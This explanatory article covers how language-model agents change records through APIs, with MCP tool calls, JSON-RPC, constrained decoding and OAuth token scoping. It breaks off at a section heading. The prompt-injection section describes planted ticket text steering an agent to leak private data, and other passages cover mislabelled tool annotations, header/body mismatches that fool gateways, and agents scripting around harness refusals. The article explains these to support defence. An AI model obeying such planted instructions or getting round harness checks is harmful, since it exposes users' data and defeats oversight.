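# How language model agents act through APIs: running SQL, updating tickets and publishing content

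## How a model that only writes text can change records in other systems

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. It cannot change a database, a support ticket or a web page by itself, so companies that use models for this work connect them to other systems with ordinary software. This software reads the model's output, picks out the passages that have the form of a request, and sends matching requests to an application programming interface (API), which lets one program ask another to read or change something.

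An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are operations such as "close a ticket". A program called the harness runs the loop, in which the model's output leads to actions and the results come back to the model. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey of how engineers build agents, that errors have worse consequences when a model can act. For example, an agent that gets a ticket number wrong closes somebody else's ticket, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake only misinforms the user.

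### What an API request contains

Most of the services that agents work with accept requests over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. MDN's *A typical HTTP session*, part of a standard reference for web developers, divides an HTTP request into three blocks. The first line gives the method, a verb such as GET or POST, and the path of the record or page in question. Headers follow, one to a line. They name the host, describe the format of the data and often carry a credential, meaning a key, password or token that tells the service who is asking. After an empty line comes the body, which holds any data that the sender wants to submit. A request to close ticket 42 might look like this:

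```
PATCH /tickets/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 20
Authorization: Bearer ABC123

{"status": "closed"}
```

The ticket service is invented, but the request follows an example in MDN's *PATCH request method* that changes one field of a user's record from "active" to "suspended". PATCH is for partial changes, so the rest of the record stays as it was. The host and path make up the address. These lines don't show whether a person, a script or a language model prompted them.

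The response has a similar structure, with a status line containing a three-digit code, then headers, then an optional body. Code 200 means success, and 404 means the server found no such record. In MDN's PATCH example, the server returns 204, "No Content", which indicates success without further details. An agent may therefore have only the status code as evidence that a ticket has closed.

A read asks a service for data. A write asks it to change something. HTTP expresses the difference through the method:

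| Method | What the request asks for | Read or write |
|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of a record or page | Read |
| QUERY | The result of a search described in the body | Read |
| POST | Processing of submitted data, often to create a record | Usually a write |
| PUT | Replacement of a whole record | Write |
| PATCH | A change to part of a record | Write |
| DELETE | Removal of a record | Write |

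However, the method is only a label. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines "safe" methods as those with which the client requests no change, and makes the application on the server responsible for honouring that meaning. The web server software cannot enforce it, so a badly written application may well alter a record in response to a GET. Many services also accept searches by POST, because long queries fit badly into an address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, note that nobody can recognise such a POST as a search without specific knowledge of the service. Their standard, published in June 2026, adds the QUERY method for this case. Until services adopt it, a rule that allows every GET and blocks every POST will let some changes through and block some harmless searches.

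A read can also do harm, because "safe" means only that a request doesn't change the server's state. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a request for an image whose address has private data added to the end. The request is a GET and changes no record, but whoever runs the server can find the data in its logs.

### "Close ticket 42", step by step

Suppose a user has a chat window open, and the harness behind it gives the model a tool named `close_ticket`, which takes a ticket number.

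1. The user types "close ticket 42". The user may have every right to close the ticket, but the sentence changes nothing by itself. The harness sends it to the model along with descriptions of the available tools.

2. The model generates a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments: `close_ticket` and 42. The call follows a schema, a fixed format that software can parse. The model has no power to act, either now or at any later step. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own."

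3. The harness finds the tool call in the output and passes it to the executor, the code that turns tool calls into real requests. The harness could also refuse, or show the call to the user and wait for approval. It has the power to stop the action: if it does not pass the call on, the ticket stays open whatever the model wrote.

4. The executor builds the PATCH request, attaches a credential and sends it. Its power is that of the credential, which may permit a good deal more than the user could do alone.

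5. The service works out from the credential who is asking, checks whether that account may edit ticket 42, and applies its own rules. It might, for instance, refuse to close a ticket that lacks a resolution note. If it accepts, it commits the change, that is, it stores the new status permanently in its database. Only the service has the power to change the record. The closed ticket is the effect, a lasting change in an outside system.

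6. The response travels back to the executor and then to the harness, which adds it to the conversation as text and runs the model again. The model generates "Ticket 42 is now closed." This sentence is output like any other, and it can be wrong. The record in the service's database settles the matter.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its models, describes the same round trip. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the application sends the tool definition, the original prompt, the tool call and the tool's output back to the model before the user gets a reply. Longer tasks take many round trips. An agent may read the ticket, find that the resolution note is missing, write one and then close the ticket. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes a cycle of planning, choosing a tool, executing and updating the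 state, which ends when the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

The executor can run on the developer's machines or elsewhere. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's servers. In both cases, ordinary code carries out the operation.

A program always stands between the model's text and the API request, and it can inspect the call. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, training material from a security company, leaves out this program when it describes a workflow in which the model itself calls the external API near the end. That may be shorthand, but taken literally it contradicts both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation. Dehghantanha classes the model as an "untrusted code generator" and argues that developers should use the intermediate program to validate its output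 before anything executes it.

### Agents that use a browser or a command line

An agent can update tickets without a dedicated ticket tool. Some harnesses let the model operate a web browser. The model receives the page as a picture or as text and generates clicks and keystrokes. Other harnesses give it a command line, for example through Anthropic's `bash` tool.

Both routes usually still end in an API request, because the ticket sits in the service's database and the service changes it only on request. When an agent clicks "Close" on a web page, the browser sends an HTTP request. This may be a POST, which MDN gives as the usual method for web forms, or a PATCH sent by a script on the page. A command-line program for the same service builds a request from what the agent typed. Linuxiac's *IETF Standardizes HTTP QUERY as Proposed Standard*, a news report, lists browsers, package managers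 and command-line tools among the software that uses HTTP methods out of the user's sight. However, a command can delete a file on the local disk without sending a request to a service, and database programs often use their own protocol instead of HTTP.

Some of these routes are much easier to supervise than others. The name of a call such as `close_ticket` shows what the agent is trying to do. A click gives only a position on a screen, and a command may start a script that does almost anything. *Agentic AI and Security* warns that blocking particular tasks becomes very hard once an application is allowed to run arbitrary commands, because the agent can write a script that does what the harness would have refused to do directly.

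### From research to ordinary practice

Researchers worked out the basic technique in 2022 and 2023. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up in Wikipedia. In February 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta presented Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. OpenAI added function calling to its commercial API in June 2023, which let developers describe their own functions and receive structured arguments in return. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol, usually by calling a service's own API. A company can write one connector for its ticket system and use it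 with any harness that supports MCP.

By 2026 tool use is a routine feature of commercial models, and the open question is how much agents may do unattended. Salt Security's *The Agentic Security Graph*, a white paper from a company that sells API security, describes a range from agents whose key decisions a person still reviews to agents that process refunds they once only drafted. Figures on how far firms have moved along this range are scarce and tend to come from vendors. Salt Security (2026) surveyed 327 security leaders early in the year. Two-thirds reported that their number of APIs had grown by more than 50% in a year, and 47% had delayed production releases over worries about API security. Neither figure measures how many records agents change. The press release's opening line also describes the delayed releases as "AI deployments", which is a stronger claim than the survey result.

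Writers often use the term "execution layer" but disagree about what it covers. Salt Security applies it to MCP servers and calls APIs the "action layer", and SecurityBrief's *Salt unveils platform to secure rising AI agent stacks* (2026) describes the scheme in much the same terms. Yet the press release with the survey results also calls APIs the execution layer, several paragraphs before it gives that label to MCP servers. In *The Agentic Stack Explained*, Schwake (2026), Salt's head of product marketing, calls MCP servers the agent's "hands" and claims that an agent cannot act without them. This is mistaken, because function calling predates MCP by more than a year and works without it. Here "execution layer" means everything between the tool call and the effect, including the executor, any MCP server, the API and the service's own processing.

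### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In the ticket 42 example, the instruction came from the user, but it can also come from someone else. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts on them as if its user had given them. For example, a stranger could file a support ticket that asks the agent to copy private data into a public comment. An agent that opens the ticket to summarise it may then generate the tool call that posts the comment.

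The weakness comes from the way models process text. The user's request, the contents of the ticket and the results of earlier tool calls all join one document, which the model continues. *Agentic AI and Security* stresses that a model cannot reliably tell the instructions in that document from the data. A harness can add a note that the ticket is for information only, but the note is not guaranteed to work. PortSwigger holds that a well-integrated model can learn to ignore instructions that appear in data, but also lists ways around that protection. Dehghantanha judges that the available defences help but are not yet reliable, which seems the safer assumption for an agent that can write to other systems.

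A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records because a user without access to that file had named it as the output file. Similarly, an employee who isn't allowed to see salary records might ask a shared agent for them. The agent's own account has permission to read the records, so the database returns the figures.

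The salary case requires no injection, since the employee asks openly. In the support-ticket case the two problems combine, because the agent uses its own permissions to carry out a stranger's instruction. The service at step five is unlikely to detect this, because the credential it checks is valid. PortSwigger therefore advises developers to treat every API that a model can reach as publicly accessible, and to put access controls in the applications behind it, where they do not depend on the model limiting its own actions.

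## How generated text becomes an API request

An action takes several written forms between a user's sentence and a changed record, and different programs produce and read them. Adding a comment to a ticket is a small write that goes through all of these forms. The example here uses a ticket with the key OPS-42 in Jira, Atlassian's ticket system.

### One comment, from declaration to result

The first form exists before the user types anything. An MCP server publishes a declaration of each tool, which the harness fetches with a request named `tools/list` and adds to the model's input. A tool for comments might have this declaration:

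```json
{
  "name": "add_comment",
  "description": "Add a comment to a ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "issueIdOrKey": {"type": "string", "description": "Ticket key"},
      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Text of the comment"}
    },
    "required": ["issueIdOrKey", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The declaration is in JSON, a text format for names and values. Its `inputSchema` follows JSON Schema, a standard for describing what JSON data may contain. This one requires two text fields and allows no others. The model uses the descriptions to decide when to call the tool, and ordinary software uses the types and the list of required fields to check the call.

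Suppose the user types "let them know on OPS-42 that the fix is live". The model generates a tool call:

```json
{"name": "add_comment",
 "arguments": {"issueIdOrKey": "OPS-42", "body": "The fix is live."}}
```

Model providers wrap the call in slightly different ways, but the name and arguments are always there. The harness copies them into a `tools/call` message and sends it to the MCP server. Under the current version of the protocol, the message looks like this:

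```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: add_comment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "add_comment",
   "arguments": {"issueIdOrKey": "OPS-42", "body": "The fix is live."},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
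     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "ticket-helper", "version": "2.3"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
```

The body follows JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a named operation in another program. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. A harness that doesn't use MCP skips this stage, and its own executor builds the request to the service.

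The MCP server now has to translate the call into something Jira accepts. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows the code of one that does this. It checks that both arguments are present, converts the plain text into Atlassian's nested format for rich text, and posts the result to Jira's address for comments:

```
POST /rest/api/3/issue/OPS-42/comment HTTP/1.1
Host: your-domain.atlassian.net
Authorization: Bearer ABC123
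Content-Type: application/json

{"body": {"type": "doc", "version": 1, "content": [
  {"type": "paragraph", "content": [
    {"type": "text", "text": "The fix is live."}]}]}}
```

The request no longer contains the tool's name, and the ticket key is now part of the address. The request also includes the credential that Jira will check. A token's scope is the set of operations it permits, and Atlassian recommends a token with the scope `write:jira-work` for this operation.

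If Jira accepts the comment, it returns code 201, "Created", and a copy of what it stored. API Evangelist, a catalogue of API descriptions, also lists 404, along with 400 for a bad request and 401 for a missing or invalid credential. The server in Glama's directory cuts a successful reply down to the comment's number, author, dates and text. It then returns these to the harness in a form like this:

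```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "{\"id\": \"10043\", \"body\": \"The fix is live.\"}"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification describes two kinds of error. It reserves protocol errors for faulty requests, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and for server faults. If the tool runs but the operation fails, perhaps because no ticket has the given key, the server should return an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text. The harness should pass this explanation to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again. A comment on the wrong ticket causes neither kind of error, because the request was valid and Jira carried it out.

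### What constrained decoding can guarantee

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary, and software picks one. Left to itself, a model will sometimes omit a required field or forget a closing bracket. Constrained decoding prevents this by limiting the choice. The software keeps track of how far the output has got through the schema and works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a valid call. It then replaces the model's probabilities with

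p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), summed over all s in A, if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

For example, once the model has written both fields of the `add_comment` call, the software allows only a closing brace (and perhaps some white space), because the schema permits no third field. The model therefore cannot produce a malformed call, even if it assigns the highest probability to a malformed continuation.

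When OpenAI introduced the feature in August 2024, a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas complied with complex ones in 93% of the company's own tests, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Constrained decoding can't guarantee compliance if the output reaches its length limit partway through a call or the model refuses the request in plain prose. Implementations also tend to support only part of JSON Schema, whereas MCP has allowed all current JSON Schema keywords since July, including conditions that make one field depend on another. Servers therefore still need to check the input they receive, as the MCP specification requires.

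Constraining the output to a schema doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right ticket. A developer could require each key to consist of "OPS-" and a number, but the schema would accept both OPS-24 and OPS-42, so the model could still confuse them. A list of permitted values, such as the tickets assigned to the user, would exclude other people's tickets, but the model could still pick the wrong one from the list. Catching the error requires information that the schema doesn't contain, such as the ticket's title, which the harness could fetch and show to the user before posting the comment.

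RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON that Tim Bray edited in 2017, recommends but does not require that the names within an object be unique. When a name occurs twice, the standard describes the behaviour of receiving software as unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, some reject the object, and some return both values.

JSON parsers can treat repeated names differently, which matters when one program checks a call and another carries it out. For example, the arguments might contain `issueIdOrKey` twice, first as OPS-42 and then as HR-7. A checking program that keeps the first value would approve a comment on OPS-42, and an executor that keeps the last value would post it on HR-7. Harness developers can prevent this by parsing the model's text once, rejecting repeated names, checking the resulting object, and giving that same object to the executor. They often have to arrange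 this themselves because some APIs, including OpenAI's, deliver the arguments as a JSON string that the application must parse.

### The MCP revision of July 2026

Until the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, a client had to exchange opening messages with a remote MCP server before calling a tool. The server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat on every later request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers that ran on several machines had to send each client back to the same machine or keep their sessions in shared storage. The revision removed both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, as the example above does, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that any machine running the server can answer it.

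Scaling was only part of the reason for dropping sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal to remove them, clients also never agreed on what a session was. Some opened a new one for each tool call and others for each launch of the application, so server developers couldn't predict how long anything stored in a session would last.

Tools that need to remember something between calls now use explicit handles. A ticket server might offer a tool that starts a draft and returns an identifier such as `draft_a1b2`, which the model passes back as an argument when it edits or publishes the draft. Database transactions and browser windows can work the same way. The project's developers report that this works better than hidden session state because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another, though they publish no measurements. However,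 the model can also pass the wrong handle, so if two drafts are open, a correctly formed call may publish the wrong one. Someone could also find a handle in a log or a conversation, so the specification advises that servers that can identify the caller check on every call whether that caller may use the handle.

#### Headers that must agree with the body

Companies often place a gateway, a program that forwards or blocks requests, between their agents and their MCP servers. The gateway used to have to parse the JSON in a request's body to find out which tool it called. The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers now repeat this information, so ordinary network software can read it.

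Repeating the tool's name in the header and the body creates the same danger as a repeated field name. A gateway could approve a request because the header names a harmless search tool, and the server could then run the deletion tool named in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires a server to compare the header with the body and reject any mismatch with HTTP code 400 and the protocol's error code −32020. Servers that follow older versions of the protocol don't make this comparison, so a gateway that relies on the headers should also check the version and reject requests that use an older one.

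The check confirms only that the header and body agree. By default, the headers omit the arguments, so a gateway can see `add_comment` but not which ticket the comment is for. A server can mark simple arguments, such as a region or a customer number, to be copied into separate headers. However, the Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers warns that the values may come from a model or a malicious client. A request with a customer number in its header therefore still needs a check that its sender is allowed to act for that customer.

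#### Confirmation in the middle of a call

Sometimes a server finds out only after it receives a call that it needs an answer from the user. Perhaps customers can read the comments on OPS-42, and the company wants a person to approve anything that customers will see. Previously the server could send a question of its own over an open connection. It now ends its reply early and returns the question as a result:

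```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {
   "confirm": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {
       "mode": "form",
       "message": "Customers can read this comment. Post it?",
       "requestedSchema": {
         "type": "object",
         "properties": {"post": {"type": "boolean"}},
         "required": ["post"]}}}},
 "requestState": "(signed by the server)"}
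```

At this point Jira has received nothing. The client asks the user the question, then resends the original `tools/call` with the answer and a new `id`. It also returns the `requestState` value unchanged, so that whichever machine receives the second request has the context of the first. Supabase, a database hosting company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data.

The returned value needs protection because it passes through the client. When the Model Context Protocol project announced the release candidate in May, it illustrated the mechanism with the question "Delete 3 files?". The `requestState` in that example is ordinary Base64 and decodes to a step number and a list of three files named a, b and c. If a server acted on such a list, a dishonest client could show the user one set of files and send back another. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore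 requires servers to treat the value as if an attacker had written it, and to sign or encrypt it if it affects what they do. It also recommends that the signed content include the user's identity, an expiry time and a digest of the original request.

Even a signature can't prove that a person saw the question, because the protocol lets the client gather the answer "from the user or other sources". A client could fill in "yes" automatically, so a server can rely on the confirmation only as far as it can trust the client.

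### Tool annotations and why clients distrust them

A declaration can also include annotations, which describe how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed them in a post in March. Four of them are true-or-false hints, and if the server leaves one out, the client should assume the more dangerous value:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if absent | What a client might do with it |
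|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation when true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, where other tools only add | True | Show a warning when true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure when true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Examine the output for untrusted content when true |

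An accurate declaration of `add_comment` would set the first three to false, because the tool changes the ticket, adds text without removing any, and posts the comment again if called a second time. The fourth depends on where the tool runs, because "outside" could mean outside the machine or outside the company.

The server's author writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't require the tool to conform to them. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only but delete files when the agent calls it. If the client skips confirmation for read-only tools, the user gets no chance to stop the deletion. An honest author may also copy an annotation from another tool and forget to change it. HTTP methods have the same weakness.

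During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification adopted a compromise: every annotation is a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server. This rule is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and controls what they declare. But according to the same post, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, which is a weak test when the user may have only just found the server online.

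The project recommends using the hints to improve what users see, and relying on network controls and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) for real guarantees. A client can safely become more cautious because of a hint, since a server gains little by falsely declaring its own tool destructive, but it needs a better reason to remove a check based on one.

### Narrow tools, general tools and generated code

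The `add_comment` tool does one thing. A developer could instead provide a single tool that sends any request to any address in Jira's API, or let the model write a program that calls the API. These designs differ in how much the model has to write correctly:

| Design | What the model writes | Context it takes up | Errors it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many narrow tools | A tool name and a few values | A declaration for every operation, unless the harness loads them on demand | Wrong tool, wrong record or wrong content |
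| One general tool | A method, an address and a complete body | One short declaration, plus any API documentation the model needs | Any mistake that the API accepts |
| Generated code | A program | Descriptions of the functions it uses | The same mistakes, plus faulty loops and conditions |

The last two are more flexible, because a general tool covers the whole API from the start, while a narrow tool can do only what its developer foresaw. But with a general tool, the model must reproduce details that a narrow tool keeps in tested code. Even people find these details hard. On Atlassian's forum, Volodymyr (2021), in *Add a Comment API Bug*, posted a request to version 2 of the Jira API next to the documentation's example for version 3. Another user, Rypel, received the error "Comment body can not be empty!", and the accepted answer corrected the structure of the request, so the text was probably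 in the wrong place rather than missing. An agent using the server in Glama's directory would have supplied only the text, and the server would have put it where Jira expects it.

A general tool also weakens the checks described so far. Its schema can require the address to be text, but it accepts both a request that adds a comment and one that deletes the ticket. The `Mcp-Name` header is `call_api` in both cases. The tool's annotations have to describe the worst thing it can do, so a cautious client either asks for confirmation of every harmless read or stops asking. SQL tools that accept any query have the same problem.

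The main argument against narrow tools is that their declarations take up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Hundreds of declarations leave less room for the task, and the provider charges for every token. In November 2025 Anthropic published a worked example in which an agent wrote code and opened only the tool definitions that the code needed. Anthropic estimated that this reduced token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The saving comes largely from loading definitions on demand, though, which doesn't require generated code. Atlassian's *Supported tools* describes a server that lists a few primary tools and lets the client look up the others as needed. The July revision of MCP also helps because it calls for servers to list their tools in a constant order, which lets providers reuse their processing of an unchanged list.

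Code is more useful when a task covers many records. To label 300 tickets with separate tool calls, a model has to generate 300 calls and read 300 results. A short loop can do the same work and keep the results out of the model's context. But a wrong condition in that loop can mislabel hundreds of tickets before the model reads any output, whereas an agent that makes one call at a time can notice the mistake after the first call. Developers can limit the damage by running the code in a sandbox that can reach Jira only through functions such as `add_comment`, so that each write still goes through the harness's checks.

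Narrow tools seem better for writes, as long as the harness loads their declarations on demand. General queries suit reading, where most mistakes only require another attempt, although a query can still expose data that it shouldn't. The distinction matters because writes are common. Atlassian reports that its MCP server handles more than five million tool calls a day and that nearly a third of them, or roughly 1.6 million, are writes.

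### How often models choose the right tool and arguments

Atlassian's count doesn't show how many of those writes reached the right ticket. If one in a thousand changed the wrong ticket, that would be about 1,600 errors a day, but the true rate could be far higher or lower. Researchers estimate such rates with benchmarks, and the estimates depend heavily on what each benchmark counts as correct.

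The simplest tests examine the call itself. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2024, began with 2,000 questions, each paired with function declarations and acceptable answers. For most questions, a program parses the model's output and checks the function's name, the required arguments, their types and their values. Some questions come with no suitable function, and the model passes by not calling one. A well-formed call with the wrong value fails, so the benchmark measures more than constrained decoding can guarantee. It is still easier than real use, because the question usually states the values the model needs, while a real user is more likely to write something like "the ticket from this morning".

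Other benchmarks measure the effects of an agent's requests. In τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra published in June 2024, a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to talk to this customer, follow a written company policy and change records through tools. At the end, a program compares the database with its expected state. An agent fails if it changes the wrong order, however convincing its final message, or if it makes every requested change plus an extra one.

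The same benchmark measures consistency as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. The model is now more than two years old, so these results don't show how often a 2026 model picks the wrong record. Repeated trials still matter when testing an agent, because one success is little evidence that it can reliably perform an operation it will repeat every day.

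Small error rates also add up within a task. If a model gets each call right with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, it gets ten calls in a row right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Real errors aren't independent. An agent that reads an error message may recover, while one that picks the wrong ticket at the start may then comment on it, reassign it and close it, all with valid calls.

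## Whose permissions the request carries

A service rejects a valid call to edit the wrong ticket if the account behind the call has no right to edit that ticket. The service checks only the credential, because the request doesn't show whether the user, a model's mistake or a stranger's text caused it. According to *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells login software, the service's log likewise shows the user's name even if a script, an agent or somebody with a stolen session made the request.

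Developers choose which account an agent uses when they connect it to a service. That account's permissions limit the damage that a mistaken or malicious request can do, however badly the model behaves.

### Keys, service accounts and delegated tokens

An API key is a string of random characters that a service typically accepts until someone deletes it. An administrator creates the key in the ticket system's settings and copies it into the configuration of the executor or the MCP server, which attaches it to every request. The service looks up the key and applies the permissions stored with it. A personal access token works the same way but has the permissions of the person who created it. If a developer sets up an agent with her own token and 40 colleagues use the agent, the log lists all their changes under her name.

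A service account belongs to a program. The company creates an account such as `support-agent` and gives it a role that covers everything the agent's users might need. The log then lists every change the agent makes under `support-agent`. To find out which employee requested a change, an investigator has to compare its timestamp with the harness's records, if the harness keeps any.

OAuth is a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The usual procedure has five steps:

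1. The harness opens the user's browser at an authorization server, a program that issues tokens for the service, and lists the scopes it wants.
2. The user logs in there, sees which application is asking and for what, and agrees.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a code that expires quickly.
4. The harness trades the code for an access token. It also presents a secret whose digest it sent in step 1, so that nobody else who intercepts the code can use it.
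5. The executor attaches the token to its requests. The service allows an operation only if the token's scopes and the user's own permissions both cover it.

| Arrangement | What the service's log shows | How to revoke access | What a misled agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The key or its owner, whoever asked | Delete the key and replace it in every program that uses it | Everything the key permits |
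| Shared service account | The account, whoever asked | Disable the account for all users at once | Everything the account may touch |
| Delegated OAuth token | The user and, on some services, the application | Withdraw one user's consent for one application | Whatever the scopes and the user's permissions both allow |

### What one bad request can reach

Suppose a support agent serves 200 employees, each of whom may see 50 customer records, and no two employees share a record. If the agent uses one service account for everyone, that account needs access to all 10,000 records. While working for one employee, the agent reads a ticket with planted instructions and generates a call for every customer record. The service returns all 10,000 records if the call uses the shared account, but only 50 if it uses that employee's token.

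The difference is smaller when employees share records. If they work in 20 teams of ten and each team shares its 50 records, the account covers only 1,000 records, and the difference falls from a factor of 200 to 20. In practice, the account may well cover more than its users need, because an administrator finds it easier to grant access to the whole system than to keep a list up to date.

The limit of 50 also applies to each employee separately. If the planted ticket misleads the agents of 30 employees who share no records, the agents reach 30 × 50 = 1,500 records in total, and the log lists their 30 requests under 30 names.

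A developer could keep the shared account and have the MCP server filter results by employee. The employee gets the same 50 records as long as every tool applies the filter and takes the employee's identity from the login. If the model fills in the identity as an argument, planted text can get it to enter a colleague's name. With delegated tokens, the service filters the records, so a faulty tool can't expose the other 9,950. Databases set such limits through roles, and ServiceNow has its own rules on whose rights an agent uses.

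Some jobs, such as a nightly one that closes stale tickets, run without a user, so there is no user token to send with their requests. Such a job needs its own account, preferably one that can only close tickets.

### Scopes, short lifetimes and token exchange

If the employee's token in the example had only a read scope, the misled agent could still read 50 records but couldn't change any. Most scopes are coarse, though. Atlassian's `write:jira-work` covers many kinds of change to every ticket the user may edit, so a token issued to post one comment on OPS-42 would also let the agent change thousands of other tickets. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application ask for narrower permissions, such as commenting on a single ticket, but only if the service supports it.

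Access tokens can also expire within minutes. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a vendor's guide, compares a stolen token that lasts 24 hours with one that lasts five minutes. It adds that a stolen token keeps working after the user logs out or revokes the session. This is true of services that check only the token's signature and expiry time, but a service that checks each token with the authorization server can reject it immediately. A short lifetime does little to limit the damage from a misled agent, because the harness often has a refresh token that lets it get new access tokens unattended, and a destructive request takes less than a second.

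A further problem arises when a request passes through several programs. The harness calls an MCP server, which calls the ticket system, and each needs to know on whose behalf. With token exchange, which the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards) adopted in 2020 as RFC 8693, the MCP server presents the user's token to an authorization server and receives a different one for the ticket system. The new token might contain this:

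```json
{"sub": "maria",
 "act": {"sub": "support-agent"},
 "aud": "https://tickets.example.com",
 "scope": "tickets:read",
 "exp": 1791331500}
```

The `sub` field names the user whose permissions apply, and `act` names the agent using them. A service can log both, for example as "support-agent, for Maria". The `aud` field names the service that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The exchange can also drop scopes, so a server that received permission to read and write can request a token that only allows reading.

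Token exchange requires an authorization server that both the MCP server and the ticket system trust. When separate companies run the two, the user normally consents a second time, and the MCP server keeps the resulting token.

#### Why an MCP server should not pass on the token it received

MCP forbids the MCP server from forwarding the user's token unchanged, although that would be simpler. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one can use the token at the others. A client could also take the token straight to the ticket system and avoid any rate limits or checks in the MCP server. The ticket system's log may also attribute the requests to a different source from the server that sent them.

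Separate tokens don't prevent every confused deputy problem. An MCP server that connects many clients to one outside service often uses a single application identity for all of them. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. A malicious client that registers with the MCP server can then gain access the user never meant to give it. Such servers must get the user's consent for each client separately before they contact the outside service.

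### MCP's authorization rules since July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that uses it over HTTP should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the older standard. When a client calls such a server without a token, the server replies with code 401 and the address of a document that names its authorization server. The client takes the user through the procedure above, specifying which MCP server the token is for, and then sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and it "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the MCP server calls another service's API, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from that service's authorization server.

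Several of the July changes deal with clients that connect to many servers, and so to many authorization servers. A malicious authorization server might trick such a client into handing over a code that an honest one issued. The client now has to record which authorization server it is using and compare that with the issuer named in the response. However, authorization servers are only advised to include their name. If the name is missing and the authorization server hasn't announced that it will include it, the client proceeds without the check. A later revision should make the name compulsory. The July rules also tie a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so the client has to register again if a service moves to another authorization server.

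Clients can still register themselves automatically, but the project has deprecated this method. The project prefers that a client identify itself with a web address and publish its name and permitted return addresses there.

The revision also clarified that when a token lacks a scope, the server should answer with code 403 and list the scopes the operation needs. A client acting for a user should then request a token with those scopes added to the ones it already had. An agent can therefore start with read access and ask for write access only when it has something to write. But permissions accumulate, so an agent that follows a planted instruction late in a session may do so with a much more powerful token than it had at the start.

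The Agentic AI Foundation points out that none of this is fundamentally new to OAuth. The rules are not meant for local MCP servers, a large group that the harness starts on the user's machine and communicates with directly. These servers should instead take their credentials, often an API key, from the environment, which is the group of settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, adds that many tools use API keys because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth.

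### How MCP servers handle credentials in practice

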